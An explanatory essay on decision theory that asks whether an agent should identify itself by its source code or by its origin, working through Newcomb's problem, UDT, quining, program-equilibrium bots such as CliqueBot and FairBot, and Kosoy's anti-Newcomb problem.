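# Should an agent identify itself by its origin or by its source code?

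## The question and the ideas it rests on

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among its options. Under some decision theories, an agent must work out which parts of the world depend on its choice, which requires a rule for what counts as "this agent". The rule hardly matters for a person, who has one body in one place, but it matters for a program, which can run in two places at once. Suppose a programmer writes the program for a robot in her workshop, and by coincidence a stranger on another continent has written the same program, letter for letter, for a robot there. Both robots receive the same input, so whatever one does, the other does too. Should the programmer's robot choose as if it were deciding for both?

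The answer can affect how much money an agent makes for its programmer. Suppose two programmers who are strangers each write the code for a robot that works only for its own programmer. Each robot has a lever, and pulling it costs the robot's programmer $10 and pays the other programmer $100. A robot that believes its choice determines what both robots do will pull, because its programmer gains $90 if both pull and nothing if neither does. But when a programmer is writing her robot's code, what the other robot does depends only on the stranger's code. She is $10 better off with a robot that doesn't pull, whether the other robot pulls (she gets $100 instead of $90) or doesn't (she gets nothing instead of losing $10).

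The robot puzzle, without the levers, comes from Vanessa Kosoy's *Identity and quining in UDT* (2015), a LessWrong post she signed as Squark. Kosoy argued that a builder knows where her machine is, so she has no reason to let it take itself to be something else merely because that other thing has the same source code. In the comments, she limited this argument to copies that arise by coincidence. If somebody copied the other robot's program from the builder's, then what the builder writes determines what both robots do, and the robot that pulls the lever is the better design because it yields $90 rather than nothing.

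A decision theory has to take a side, because comparing options means comparing what would happen under each. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) explain in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* why this is hard. A deterministic agent in a deterministic world will take exactly one action. To evaluate any other action, one needs a rule for constructing an imaginary world in which the agent takes it, and the rule must specify what changes along with the action and what stays the same. Their example is a prisoner's dilemma that two identical agents play once. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The better move depends on whether the rule lets the other agent's move change with one's own. If the other agent cooperates with a fixed probability *p*, cooperating is worth 2*p* and defecting is worth 2*p* + 1, so defecting is better.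 If the two moves change together, cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better.

Two rules give different answers to what should vary. Under *identity by source code*, an agent's choice determines what every instance of its program does. Under *identity by origin*, Kosoy's alternative, an agent chooses as if determining what its precursor produced. The *precursor* is whatever produced the agent's program, which may be a programmer, another program, or the agent itself before its latest self-modification. The resulting agent is the *successor*.

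### Programs, policies and Newcomb's problem

An agent's *source code* is the program text that it runs. Its *policy* is the complete mapping from its possible inputs to its outputs, which one can picture as a table with a row for each input. Programs with different source code can have the same policy. For example, one program might double a number by multiplying it by two, and another by adding the number to itself.

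The standard test case for theories of choice is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick discussed in 1969. An open box holds $1,000. A closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the closed box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Before the agent chooses, a reliable predictor, usually called Omega, has examined the agent, often by simulating it. Omega has put the $1,000,000 in the closed box only if it predicted one-boxing.

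| | Omega predicted one-boxing | Omega predicted two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*Causal decision theory* (CDT) ranks acts by what they cause and holds everything else fixed. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, adds that it does so even when an act is a sign of something bad that the act does not cause. By the time the agent chooses, the million is either in the closed box or not, and the choice cannot change that. If the agent gives probability *q* to the million being there, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000*q* and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000*q* + 1,000. So a CDT agent takes both boxes, whatever *q* is. Omega foresaw this and left the closed box empty, so the agent gets $1,000.

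An agent that follows *updateless decision theory* (UDT) picks the policy that is best if its program computes it, judged before any input is taken into account. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) describes the procedure. The algorithm scores every possible mapping from inputs to outputs without using any input, selects the one with the highest expected utility, and only then looks up the input it has received. In Newcomb's problem, Omega's simulation runs the agent's program. If the program one-boxes, so does the simulation, and the payoff is $1,000,000; if it two-boxes, the payoff is $1,000. A UDT agent therefore takes one box. Even if Omega simulates the agent faithfully but misreads the result with probability *e*, one-boxing remains the better policy as long as *e* is below 0.4995.

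The calculation works only if the agent regards Omega's simulation as another instance of itself. In *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010), the LessWrong contributor AlephNeil explained that UDT rests on the philosophical view that there is no difference in principle between a person and an automaton that functions identically. UDT's best-known success therefore already relies on identity by source code, and anyone who wants to replace that criterion has to find another way to derive one-boxing.

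*Counterfactual mugging*, a problem that Vladimir Nesov introduced in 2009, illustrates what the word "updateless" adds. Newcomb's problem does not, because it gives the agent no informative input. In counterfactual mugging, Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. In the version that Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) works through, the agent starts with $100. A policy of paying on heads leaves it with nothing half the time and $10,100 the other half, an average of $5,050, while refusing leaves it with $100 every time. Once the agent has seen heads, paying looks like a pure loss, and a CDT agent refuses. A UDT agent pays, because it still evaluates its policy across both outcomes of the coin toss.

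Some people deny that the agent who ends up richer has chosen better. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz defends taking both boxes in a version of Newcomb's problem where the boxes are transparent, because the agent is then guaranteed $1,000 more than it would get from taking one. He grants that most two-boxers leave with $1,000 and almost all one-boxers leave with a million. The dispute over source code and origin is mostly among people who side with the one-boxers. Kosoy wants a theory that keeps the million in Newcomb's problem and does better than UDT elsewhere.

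### Uncertainty about one's own output

A UDT agent has to consider what would follow from each possible output of its program, although the program is fixed and gives only one. While deliberating, the agent does not know which. It is in a similar position to someone who has never computed the ten-billionth decimal digit of pi. The digit is fixed, but before calculating it one may reasonably assign probability 1/10 to its being zero. Uncertainty about the result of a computation one has not carried out is called *logical uncertainty*. Kosoy, in the thread under *Identity and quining in UDT*, describes it as a way of using a limited amount of computing to assign probabilities to the outcome of a computation that needs more. The probabilities depend on how much computing is available.

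Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* doesn't specify how the agent works out what would follow from each output. It gives the agent a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies those beliefs. A different program that always gives the same outputs as the agent is tied to its choice as tightly as an exact copy is, and a program that agrees with it on only some inputs is partly tied to it. Kosoy's worry about the robot therefore applies beyond the unlikely case of two programs with identical source code. She notes that, more realistically, the other program's output would be correlated with the agent's own under logical uncertainty.

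### Programs that contain their own text

An agent that identifies itself by its source code must be able to recognise that code when it turns up in a description of the world. So it needs its own full text, and here there is an apparent obstacle, since a program that quotes itself would seem to have to be longer than itself. *Quining*, a construction that takes its name from the philosopher W. V. Quine, gets round it. Here is a two-line program in the language Python that prints exactly its own text:

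```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template as `s`. The last line fills in the template with a quotation of the template itself. In the template, `%r` marks where the quotation goes, `\n` is a line break, and `%%` becomes a single percent sign. The program contains a description of part of itself and a recipe for rebuilding the rest, rather than a complete copy of itself.

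A program that has its own text can do more than print it. If `s % s` is wrapped in Python's length function in both lines, the program prints 50, the number of characters in the altered program, counting the line break as one. A theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938, now known as the recursion theorem, generalizes this trick. For any computable procedure that takes a program's text as an input, there is a program that carries out the procedure on its own text. In symbols, for every computable function *f*(*e*, *x*) there is a program with text *e* whose result on each input *x* is *f*(*e*, *x*), including the case in which both run forever. A definition such as "the agent that searches the world for instances of this very agent and then picks the best policy for them" is therefore not viciously circular.

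An agent that has its own source code cannot learn its decision in advance by running that code, because the run would have to include another such run, and so on without end. But a commenter who doubted Kosoy's proposal pointed out under *Identity and quining in UDT* that an agent that finds copies of itself in the world can infer that they compute the same function it does, whatever that function turns out to be. In many problems, that is enough for the copies to coordinate. The agent does need access to its source code, which humans do not seem to have, and Kosoy opens her post by asking which decision theory agents without this access are supposed to use.

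### Reflective consistency

An agent is *reflectively consistent* if, given the choice, it would not replace its own decision procedure with another. CDT fails this test on Newcomb's problem. Suppose that on Monday somebody offers to rewrite a CDT agent as a one-boxer, that Omega will examine the agent on Tuesday, and that it will present the boxes on Wednesday. The rewrite would causally affect what Omega finds, and therefore what goes into the closed box. Accepting is worth $1,000,000 and declining is worth $1,000, so by its own standard the agent should accept. drnickbone's *Problematic Problems for TDT* (2012) makes the general point that the newer theories make an agent act as a CDT agent will wish it had committed to acting before it met the problem.

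The CDT agent's answer depends on when the offer comes. If it comes on Tuesday night, after the examination, the agent turns it down, because the boxes are already full or empty and the rewrite can only cost it $1,000. Soares and Fallenstein find the same pattern in their prisoner's dilemma. Someone writing the code of an agent that will then play against a perfect copy of itself should make it cooperate, but someone who can change an agent's code after the copying and before the play should make it defect. Kosoy raises a similar question about coincidental copies, which is whether the other instance of the program descends from the programmer's decision or merely matches the result.

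### Where the dispute comes from

According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, a wiki page that Issa Rice started, Wei Dai posted the theory on LessWrong on 13 August 2009. This first version had no name and chose an output separately for each input. A further post, on 18 February 2010, changed the theory to choose whole policies. Another theory from the same period, *timeless decision theory* (TDT), has an agent choose as if it were setting the output of the abstract computation it implements. Eliezer Yudkowsky devised TDT, sketched it in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), and published a full paper in 2010. In the sketch, he claimed to have reflectively consistent, winning answers to 95% of the Newcomb-like problems he had seen in the literature.

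A commenter on Wei Dai's post soon proposed an idea close to identity by origin. The commenter imagined two people who each design an AI, knowing that the AIs will later play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma without seeing each other's code. The commenter thought the AIs should defect if their designers would want them to, and wanted a rule that implies this without a special exception. The proposed rule was "do what my creator would want me to do". When the agent receives an input, it works out what output its creator would have listed for that input in a giant lookup table, given unlimited time, and returns that output. Someone replied that this could be called "pass the buck" decision theory. The commenter left open how the rule related to timeless and updateless reasoning.

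A flaw in the existing theories made the question urgent. By 25 May 2012, drnickbone had described problems in which Omega simulates a TDT agent regardless of who is actually playing, and a TDT agent earns less than a CDT agent. On 17 March 2015, Kosoy published the corresponding case for UDT, which she named the anti-Newcomb problem. She attributed the flaw to the agent using too little information to define its identity, and proposed that it use information about its origin rather than its source code alone.

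## Defining the agent by its source code

Kosoy wrote down the rule that she wanted to replace as a formula. It is the first equation in *Identity and quining in UDT*, and it defines what a UDT agent does when it identifies itself by its source code:

```
A(i) := ( argmax_{f: I → O}  E[ U() | ∀ j ∈ I: A(j) = f(j) ] )(i)
```

An agent that receives the input *i* looks for the policy that would yield the most utility if its own program computed that policy. It then returns that policy's output for *i*.

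| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *A* | The agent's program; *A*(*i*) is its output on the input *i* |
| *i* | The input that the agent has actually received |
| *I*, *O* | The set of possible inputs and the set of possible outputs |
| *f*: *I* → *O* | A policy, which lists one output for each possible input |
| *U*() | The universe program, which runs the whole world and returns a number, the utility |
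| ∀ *j* ∈ *I*: *A*(*j*) = *f*(*j*) | The supposition that on every possible input *j*, *A* gives the output that *f* lists |
| E[ ] | The expected value of what stands before the vertical bar, on the supposition that stands after it |
| argmax | The policy for which this expected value is highest |

*A* appears on both sides of the formula. To work out what follows from a supposition about *A*, the program needs the text of *A*, which is its own source code, and it obtains this by quining.

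The universe program *U* doesn't take the agent's choice as input, or any other input, because the agent is already somewhere inside it, perhaps in several places. The formula has no symbol for "the robot in the workshop". It links the agent to the world only through the supposition about *A*, so the agent is in effect wherever the result of *U* depends on what *A* outputs.

*U*() returns one definite number, so the expected value reflects the agent's logical uncertainty about what that number is. The formula defines the best choice but is impractical to run directly. A 32-bit input has about 4.3 billion possible values, so even with only two possible outputs, there are 2 to the power of 4.3 billion policies.

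### Two worked examples

In Newcomb's problem the agent gets no informative input, so a single placeholder will do. The universe program is then short:

```
def U():
    closed_box = 1000000 if A("boxes") == "one" else 0
    if A("boxes") == "one":
        return closed_box
    return closed_box + 1000
```

The program *A* runs twice, first as Omega's simulation and then as the agent's actual choice. If *A* returns "one", both runs return "one", so the rule selects one box, as before. The agent would get $1,001,000 only if the two runs differed, and no policy makes them differ.

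The same thing happens in a prisoner's dilemma between two instances of one program. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets 0.

```
def U():
    return payoff(A("game"), A("game"))
```

Here `payoff` returns what the first player gets. *U*() is 5 if *A* cooperates and 1 if it defects. Both instances therefore cooperate, whereas an agent that took the other player's move as fixed would defect.

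Soares and Fallenstein stress that agents of this kind can be selfish. Each cares only about its own payoff and cooperates because the two payoffs must be equal. The formula captures this selfishness only while the situation is symmetric. The definition of *A* includes *U*, so both instances maximise the same number, here the first player's payoff. If the inputs were "player 1" and "player 2" instead of "game", there would be four policies. The best would be to defect as player 1 and cooperate as player 2, which gives player 1 the full 6 and player 2 nothing. The formula can express "my payoff" only by naming a particular place in the world.

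### Three grades of sameness

So far the two instances have had identical text. Now suppose somebody adds one comment line to the second player's program. A comment is a note for human readers that the computer skips, so the program behaves exactly as before.

If "the same program" means *identical text*, the two players no longer run the same program, so neither has reason to think its choice determines the other's. If each treats the other's move as fixed, both defect, and each gets 1 instead of 5 because of a note that doesn't affect what either program does.

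A looser standard is *the same function*, which requires only that two programs give the same output on every input. The commented program meets it, and so does a faithful translation into another programming language. Kosoy's formula fits this standard better than the strict one, because the agent makes a supposition about what *A* outputs. If the agent can prove that the commented program always gives the same output as *A*, then supposing that *A* cooperates means supposing that the other player does too. The universe program need not contain the text of *A*. The agent uses the text to identify a computation, and must then work out what depends on that computation.

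An agent can't always tell whether another program computes the same function as its own source code, because no algorithm can decide this for every pair of programs. Suppose a program first runs another program *Q* and then returns 0. It computes the same function as "return 0" exactly when *Q* eventually stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every *Q*. Soares and Fallenstein raise a practical version of the problem in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, asking how a UDT agent is supposed to recognise its own algorithm in an opponent whose code is obfuscated or written in a foreign programming language.

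One answer Soares and Fallenstein discuss is to have the agent search for proofs about the world instead of looking for copies of itself. The agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and, for each action, looks for a proof that the world yields that outcome if its program outputs that action. It takes the first action for which it finds such a proof. In the prisoner's dilemma above, it starts with the payoff of 6 and finds no proof, since the two players always match. It moves on to 5, finds a proof that cooperating yields 5, and cooperates. It never has to locate the other instance, because a proof about the outcome already takes account of every place where the program runs. The method needs an oracle that can tell whether a proof exists, so they offer it as a definition of the best action, not a practical algorithm.

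The loosest standard is *correlated outputs*. Two programs may compute different functions and still be linked, in that learning one's output would change a reasonable estimate of the other's. Suppose the other player's move matches the agent's with probability *r*, whichever move the agent makes. Cooperating is worth 5*r*, and defecting is worth *r* + 6(1 − *r*), or 6 − 5*r*, so cooperating is better whenever *r* is above 0.6. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of an opponent that makes the same move as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite move otherwise. With these payoffs, cooperating against it is worth 4 and defecting is worth 2.

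The 80% in that example is given. Usually the agent would have to estimate it, and Soares and Fallenstein point out that this is harder than detecting perfect copies. They have no general account of how a change in one algorithm's output should affect another algorithm that never refers to it. So an agent that identifies itself by its source code has a precise definition of itself, but in most realistic cases it has only a vague idea of what its choice affects.

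### Programs that read each other

Game theorists have tried different standards for counting two programs as the same, in games where programs read each other's source code before they move. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), which brings language models into this setting, defines a *program equilibrium* as a set of programs in which no player could do better by changing only its own program. The programmer makes the choice here, and the program may just do what its text specifies, without containing any decision theory.

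The simplest program of this kind is CliqueBot, which *Math for AI safety* (2026) defines as cooperating if and only if the opponent's source code is byte-for-byte identical to its own. It needs quining to make the comparison. Two CliqueBots cooperate and get 5 each. If one programmer submits anything else, the CliqueBot defects and the other program gets at most 1. So a pair of CliqueBots is a program equilibrium, and cooperation is stable in a game where it normally isn't. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium. As *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes, any equilibrium of the original game carries over if each player submits a program that always makes the equilibrium move.

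CliqueBot cooperates only with programs whose text is identical to its own, which makes it fragile. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, by LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, traces the idea to R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988, who arrived at it independently. Howard wrote his version in BASIC and McAfee wrote his as a formula of recursion theory, so the two would not match. The game theorist Caspar Oesterheld told Filan in a February 2026 podcast interview, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, that an extra space would break the scheme. So would writing "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate" in place of "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect".

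The comment line has a stranger effect on CliqueBot than on the players above. CliqueBot rebuilds its own text from a template, like the self-printing program in the previous section. If somebody adds the comment outside the template, the program still rebuilds the old text, without the comment. It therefore cooperates with the original CliqueBot, whose text matches, while the original detects the added comment and defects. The commented program gets 0 and the original gets 6. The two programs still compute the same function, because both compare the opponent with the old text, and they make different moves only because they face different opponents. If somebody also adds the comment to the template, each program finds that the other's text differs from its own, and both defect. They then compute different functions, since each cooperates with a text that the other rejects.

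Programs can also exploit textual tests through deception. Oesterheld recalled an early tournament, around 2014, in which many programs checked whether the opponent's code contained a particular word. He thought the winner contained the right words and defected anyway.

LaVictoire and colleagues wanted programs that could cooperate without having been written to match. They analysed one called FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it can prove, using Peano arithmetic (a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers), that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each is looking for a proof about a program that is looking for a proof about it.

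Let *P* be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If *P* has a proof, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, and so will cooperate. Peano arithmetic can verify this, so it proves "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true". By Löb's theorem (1955), whenever Peano arithmetic proves a statement of this form, it also proves *P*. So the proof exists, and both FairBots cooperate. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) derives the same equilibrium. Neither side gains by deviating, because if Peano arithmetic proves only truths, FairBot never finds a proof that a defector cooperates. It therefore defects against any program that defects against it, and that program gets 1.

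Comments and spaces make no difference to FairBot, and LaVictoire and colleagues show that two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. FairBot also doesn't require its opponent to compute the same function. It cooperates with PrudentBot, a more demanding program that also checks, using slightly stronger axioms, that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. The two have different policies, since against a program that always cooperates, PrudentBot defects and gets 6, while FairBot cooperates and gets 5. They still cooperate with each other because each can prove that the other will cooperate with it.

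Oesterheld described a simpler program that comes closer to Kosoy's formula. It cooperates if it can find a proof that *if it cooperates, the opponent cooperates too*. Against an exact copy the proof is trivial, because both halves of the statement are the same. Against a copy with different spacing it is almost as easy. A UDT agent works out what would follow from each of its possible outputs. This program does so only for cooperation, so it too cooperates with an opponent that would have cooperated regardless.

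Simulation can take the place of proof. A program that runs its opponent and copies the result will never finish if the opponent does the same. Oesterheld's program avoids this by cooperating outright with a small probability *ε* and otherwise simulating the opponent and copying the opponent's move. Two such programs simulate each other back and forth until one cooperates outright, and each program above it in the chain then copies that move. The average number of nested simulations is (1 − *ε*)/*ε*, or 99 if *ε* is 0.01. Against this program, always defecting earns 1 + 5*ε*, or 1.05 in the same case, whereas cooperating earns 5.

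Defining a program that responds only to behaviour is surprisingly hard. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), by Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, attempts it for programs that simulate their opponents. Such a program could, for instance, learn whether its opponent's text is identical to CliqueBot's by simulating the opponent in a game against CliqueBot. Oesterheld explained that the definition therefore also has to restrict which programs a simulated opponent may be shown.

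Full access to the other program is a strong assumption. Oesterheld gives the example of a player who uses a language model and whose opponent knows the prompt but not all of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. He has also worked on games where each player learns only how similar the other program is to its own. These games are closer to the standard of correlated outputs, and he reports some results in which such limited information yields only good equilibria. Full transparency allows many lopsided equilibria. For example, one programmer can threaten to defect permanently unless the other's program always cooperates, while her own cooperates only 60% of the time. With the payoffs above, she would get 5.4 and the other player would get 3. The other player has no better reply, because mutual defection would give only 1.

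All this work supports looser standards than identical text, because programs that use them can cooperate with more partners without becoming easy to exploit. It doesn't show what an agent should take its own choice to determine. Oesterheld considers the relation between the two questions unsettled. He notes that asking which program a person should submit is less philosophical than asking what a program should do when others are predicting it.

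### Agents that cannot read their own code

Kosoy's formula requires an agent to have the text of its own source code, which people apparently don't have. One could try replacing that text with something a person does know. Under one such proposal, a person's choice determines what everyone with the same memories and experiences does.

This goes wrong when two people have identical memories but one of them has a rootkit, software that conceals itself in a system and takes control of it. The rootkit makes its host defect, and nothing in either person's experience reveals it. If the two play the prisoner's dilemma above, the person without the rootkit may reason that someone with the same memories will make the same choice, and so cooperate and get 0.

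A person might instead ask whether the reasoning that leads to their decision would also occur to the other player and convince them. This resembles quining, since the reasoning has to refer to a copy of itself in another mind. But it treats the reasoning as a small agent with perfect knowledge of itself, and the person has to accept without proof that this knowledge is correct. The host of the rootkit could follow all of the reasoning, find it convincing and still defect.

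Defenders of the formula can reply that complete self-knowledge is often unnecessary. People recognise themselves well enough in ordinary life because nothing else closely resembles them. An exact specification becomes important when many near-copies exist and the agent must work out which ones its choice affects. Nobody has a mathematical theory of how an agent could do this from partial self-knowledge, so one can regard quining as a simplification that makes the problem tractable. A commenter under *Identity and quining in UDT* defended it this way, noting that it lets researchers use provability logic, which has fast methods for computing what agents will do. Kosoy later answered that a person can follow a procedure that has access to its own text, even if the person's brain doesn't.

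The rootkit would also defeat an agent with access to its code if the agent's copy were incomplete. CliqueBot with a comment outside its template is in this position, because the text it rebuilds no longer matches its actual source code. So the formula still works for agents that have their full text, but it doesn't tell other agents what to do.

### Which function does a physical system compute?

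A program on a page has a definite text, but somebody has to decide which program a physical robot is running. Suppose a component has two inputs and one output, and its output voltage is high only when both inputs are high. If high voltage stands for 1 and low for 0, the component computes AND, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. If high stands for 0 and low for 1, the same component computes OR, which gives 0 only when both inputs are 0. Both readings fit the component's physics equally well. If there is no fact about which function an object computes, there may be no fact about whether two robots compute the same one.

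The philosopher William MacAskill raised this difficulty in a 2019 critique of functional decision theory, a later relative of UDT that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed. Soares and Fallenstein had already conceded part of it when they wrote that a UDT agent representing the world as a graph needs a way to separate algorithms from the physical processes that implement them, and that they had no formal account of how to do this.

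The agent can avoid some of the difficulty by asking how the other player's move depends on its own, rather than whether they both run the same function. Suppose the other player in the prisoner's dilemma is certain to make the opposite move to the agent's. One could say that it runs a different function, or that it runs the same function with the labels reversed. Under either description, cooperating is worth 0 and defecting is worth 6, so the agent should defect. The choice depends on which physical events go with which outputs of *A*, and relabelling the voltages doesn't change that.

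This reply requires the agent to work out what would happen if its program gave a different output from the one it actually gives. Schwarz denies that anyone knows how to do this. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he points out that "this program outputs *x*" is a mathematical claim. If it is false, it is necessarily false, and in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a necessary falsehood. If we suppose that the theory recommends two-boxing, we could derive that the closed box is empty, that it holds a million, or that it contains a round square.

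Soares and Fallenstein give an example in which this goes wrong. A program always outputs Low, in a world where High yields 3, Med yields 2 and Low yields 1. Their proof search looks for the program's best option. It is provable that the program doesn't output Med, so it is also provable that *if* it outputs Med, the result is 3. If the search tries Med before High, it picks Med. They report that the error cannot arise when the program under study is the proof search itself, which does get the best outcome that it can prove to be attainable. Kosoy's formula avoids the problem by using probabilities. Each policy can have a probability above zero, and supposing that the agent follows it needn't lead to contradiction, but only while the agent hasn't worked out its own output. How to assign the probabilities is still an open question.

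Schwarz also asks what else changes under the supposition. If a theory gives one answer in one problem and a different answer in another, can an agent suppose that the first answer changes while the second stays the same? Kosoy's formula specifies this for a single program, because each policy fixes the outputs for all inputs at once, but it doesn't do the same for other programs that resemble *A*.

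There is more than one way to decide which function counts as the agent. *Notes on "Can you control the past"* identifies the agent with its decision algorithm, which is much smaller than the whole person and so exists in many more places and times. In the version of functional decision theory that Schwarz describes, the agent evaluates an act by supposing that the theory always recommends it, which also changes what every other follower of the theory throughout history does. His example is a man deciding whether to have children. The man knows that children would make him miserable, but he values existing, and he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended having no children, the man would probably not exist, so the theory recommends that he have them despite the misery.

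Whether Kosoy's formula gives the same advice depends on whether the man's memories count as part of the program or part of the input. If they are part of the program, his father ran a different program, and the link between their choices may be weak. If they are part of the input, father and son may be running the same program on different inputs, and the best policy has to take both inputs into account. A single robot, with its code and memory file, can be described either way. The formula takes *A* and *I* as given, so a programmer has to choose one of these descriptions before using it.

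## The anti-Newcomb problem

An agent that identifies itself by its program can miss out on money that other agents easily collect, even after a programmer has settled what counts as its program. This happens in a version of Newcomb's problem where Omega decides what to put in the closed box by simulating an agent that runs a specific decision theory, regardless of who is playing. A player that runs the same theory treats the simulated agent's choice as its own.

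### Omega simulates someone else

drnickbone described such a case in 2012, as Problem 1 of *Problematic Problems for TDT*. Omega, who is always truthful, tells the player that it has already simulated an agent running TDT in this very problem. Omega filled the closed box by the usual rule, going by what the simulated agent did, which it doesn't reveal.

As in Newcomb's problem, a TDT player can prove that it and the simulated agent will choose alike, so it takes one box and gets $1,000,000. Any other player can follow the same reasoning, conclude that the simulated agent took one box, and safely take both boxes for $1,001,000. The difference is only $1,000, but drnickbone points out that the open box could hold anything up to $1,000,000, which would give the other player up to twice as much as the TDT player.

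The simulated agent also hears Omega announce that it has run a simulation. For that agent, the announcement is false unless Omega ran an earlier simulation, which starts an infinite regress. Omega can avoid this by saying that either it has run the simulation or the listener is inside it. "TDT" must also refer to one definite program. drnickbone wondered whether it does, but noted that Omega could remove the doubt by publishing the simulated agent's source code. Each version of TDT would then do worse than other agents on the version of the problem that simulates it.

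Kosoy's version, which she called the UDT anti-Newcomb problem, names UDT instead. (She added a link to drnickbone's post after drnickbone pointed out the precedent.) In the notation of the previous section, where `A` is the player's program, it looks like this:

```
def U():
    closed_box = 1000000 if UDT("boxes") == "one" else 0
    if A("boxes") == "one":
        return closed_box
    return closed_box + 1000
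```

In the anti-Newcomb problem, the line that fills the closed box runs `UDT` instead of `A`, whoever is playing. If the player is a UDT agent, both calls run the same program, so the problem is the same as Newcomb's and the agent takes one box for $1,000,000. If the player is a CDT agent, `UDT` still returns "one" whatever the player does, so the closed box is full. The CDT agent takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. *Identity and quining in UDT* misprints this sum as "$1,000,1000".

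The table also includes the cases in which Omega simulates a CDT agent or an agent running XDT, Kosoy's placeholder for the correct theory. The XDT entries are the choices Kosoy expects that theory to make.

| Omega simulates | UDT player | CDT player | XDT player |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player (Newcomb's problem) | One box, $1,000,000 | Both boxes, $1,000 | One box, $1,000,000 |
| UDT | One box, $1,000,000 | Both boxes, $1,001,000 | Both boxes, $1,001,000 |
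| CDT | Both boxes, $1,000 | Both boxes, $1,000 | Both boxes, $1,000 |
| XDT | Both boxes, $1,000 | Both boxes, $1,000 | Both boxes, $1,000 |

The UDT agent can't do better in the second row by taking both boxes, because the agent that Omega simulates would also take both and the closed box would be empty. A commenter on drnickbone's post described these as problems where one agent's best possible result may be worse than the best result any agent can get.

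The programmer's position is different. Suppose she is writing a robot that will play the UDT anti-Newcomb problem. Omega will simulate UDT whatever she writes, so the million will be in the closed box. She should write a robot that takes both boxes, and a UDT robot costs her $1,000. The mistake resembles the one in the lever puzzle, where a robot that takes itself to be deciding for a stranger's robot pulls a lever that its programmer would rather it left alone. (Kosoy adds that a UDT agent facing this problem would rewrite itself if it could.)

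A similar problem arises even when Omega doesn't single out one theory, as it might seem to do with UDT. In a variant from the comments on *Problematic Problems for TDT*, Omega tosses a fair coin, simulates a CDT agent on heads and a TDT agent on tails, and then fills the closed box in the usual way. A TDT player takes one box and gets $1,000,000 half the time, an average of $500,000. A CDT player takes both and gets an average of $501,000. (The comment gives $500,500, which leaves out the $1,000 that the CDT player still collects when the closed box is empty.) If the TDT player took both boxes as well, each would get only $1,000.

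Another commenter replied that CDT is still the theory making the mistake in this variant, but happens to lose less money by it. The arithmetic supports this, because changing a theory's choice from two boxes to one raises its agents' average payoff by $499,000, whatever the other theory does. The CDT agent ends up ahead because it benefits from the TDT agent's choice as much as the TDT agent does, and also keeps the $1,000.

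Omega can produce the same effect without naming any theory. Suppose it picks the agent to simulate at random from a large population, and a share *s* of that population runs the player's program. Taking one box instead of both adds $1,000,000*s* to the player's average payoff and costs it $1,000. An agent that identifies itself by its source code therefore takes one box if *s* is above 0.001, and both boxes if its program is rarer than that. Agents with rare programs get $1,000 more on average than agents with common ones.

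### Should XDT settle for $1,000?

If UDT fails on the problem that names UDT, XDT would presumably fail on the one that names XDT. Kosoy expects an XDT agent to take both boxes there and leave with $1,000. She grants that this may seem surprising but denies that it is a defect.

In *Identity and quining in UDT*, Kosoy argues from the precursor's position. Omega fills the boxes by simulating XDT, whatever theory the successor follows. If the precursor knows that XDT takes both boxes, it knows that the closed box will be empty. A successor would then get $1,000 by taking both boxes and nothing by taking only the closed one. No other program would earn more than an XDT agent, so the precursor has no reason to build something else. She notes that even a UDT agent would take both boxes, because Omega isn't simulating UDT.

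In the comments, a LessWrong contributor called Manfred objected to the argument's opening premise, "if the precursor knows that XDT takes both boxes". Only an XDT agent's decision determines what is in the closed box, so the agent does better by taking one box, for $1,000,000, than by taking both, for $1,000. Kosoy gave the payoffs as $1,000 for taking both boxes and $0 for taking one. Manfred accused her of begging the question, because those figures already assume what the correct theory would do.

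Kosoy answered that they disagree about the word "correct". She uses it for the algorithm that a rational precursor should build, meaning one that yields at least as much as any other algorithm the precursor could have built instead. Manfred accepted this definition but thought that Kosoy was applying it by looking for a stable point, whereas he would look for a maximum. Comparing the two things XDT might do in the problem that is defined in terms of XDT shows the difference most easily.

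| | An XDT player gets | The best that any other program gets |
|---|---|---|
| XDT takes one box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| XDT takes both boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Manfred compares the two figures in the first column and picks the larger. Kosoy compares the figures within each row. In the top row, a precursor could do $1,000 better by building a program that takes both boxes. XDT would then not be the program to build, which contradicts Kosoy's definition. In the bottom row, no other program does better. Her premise therefore follows from her definition, and Manfred's charge of begging the question applies to the definition rather than the argument.

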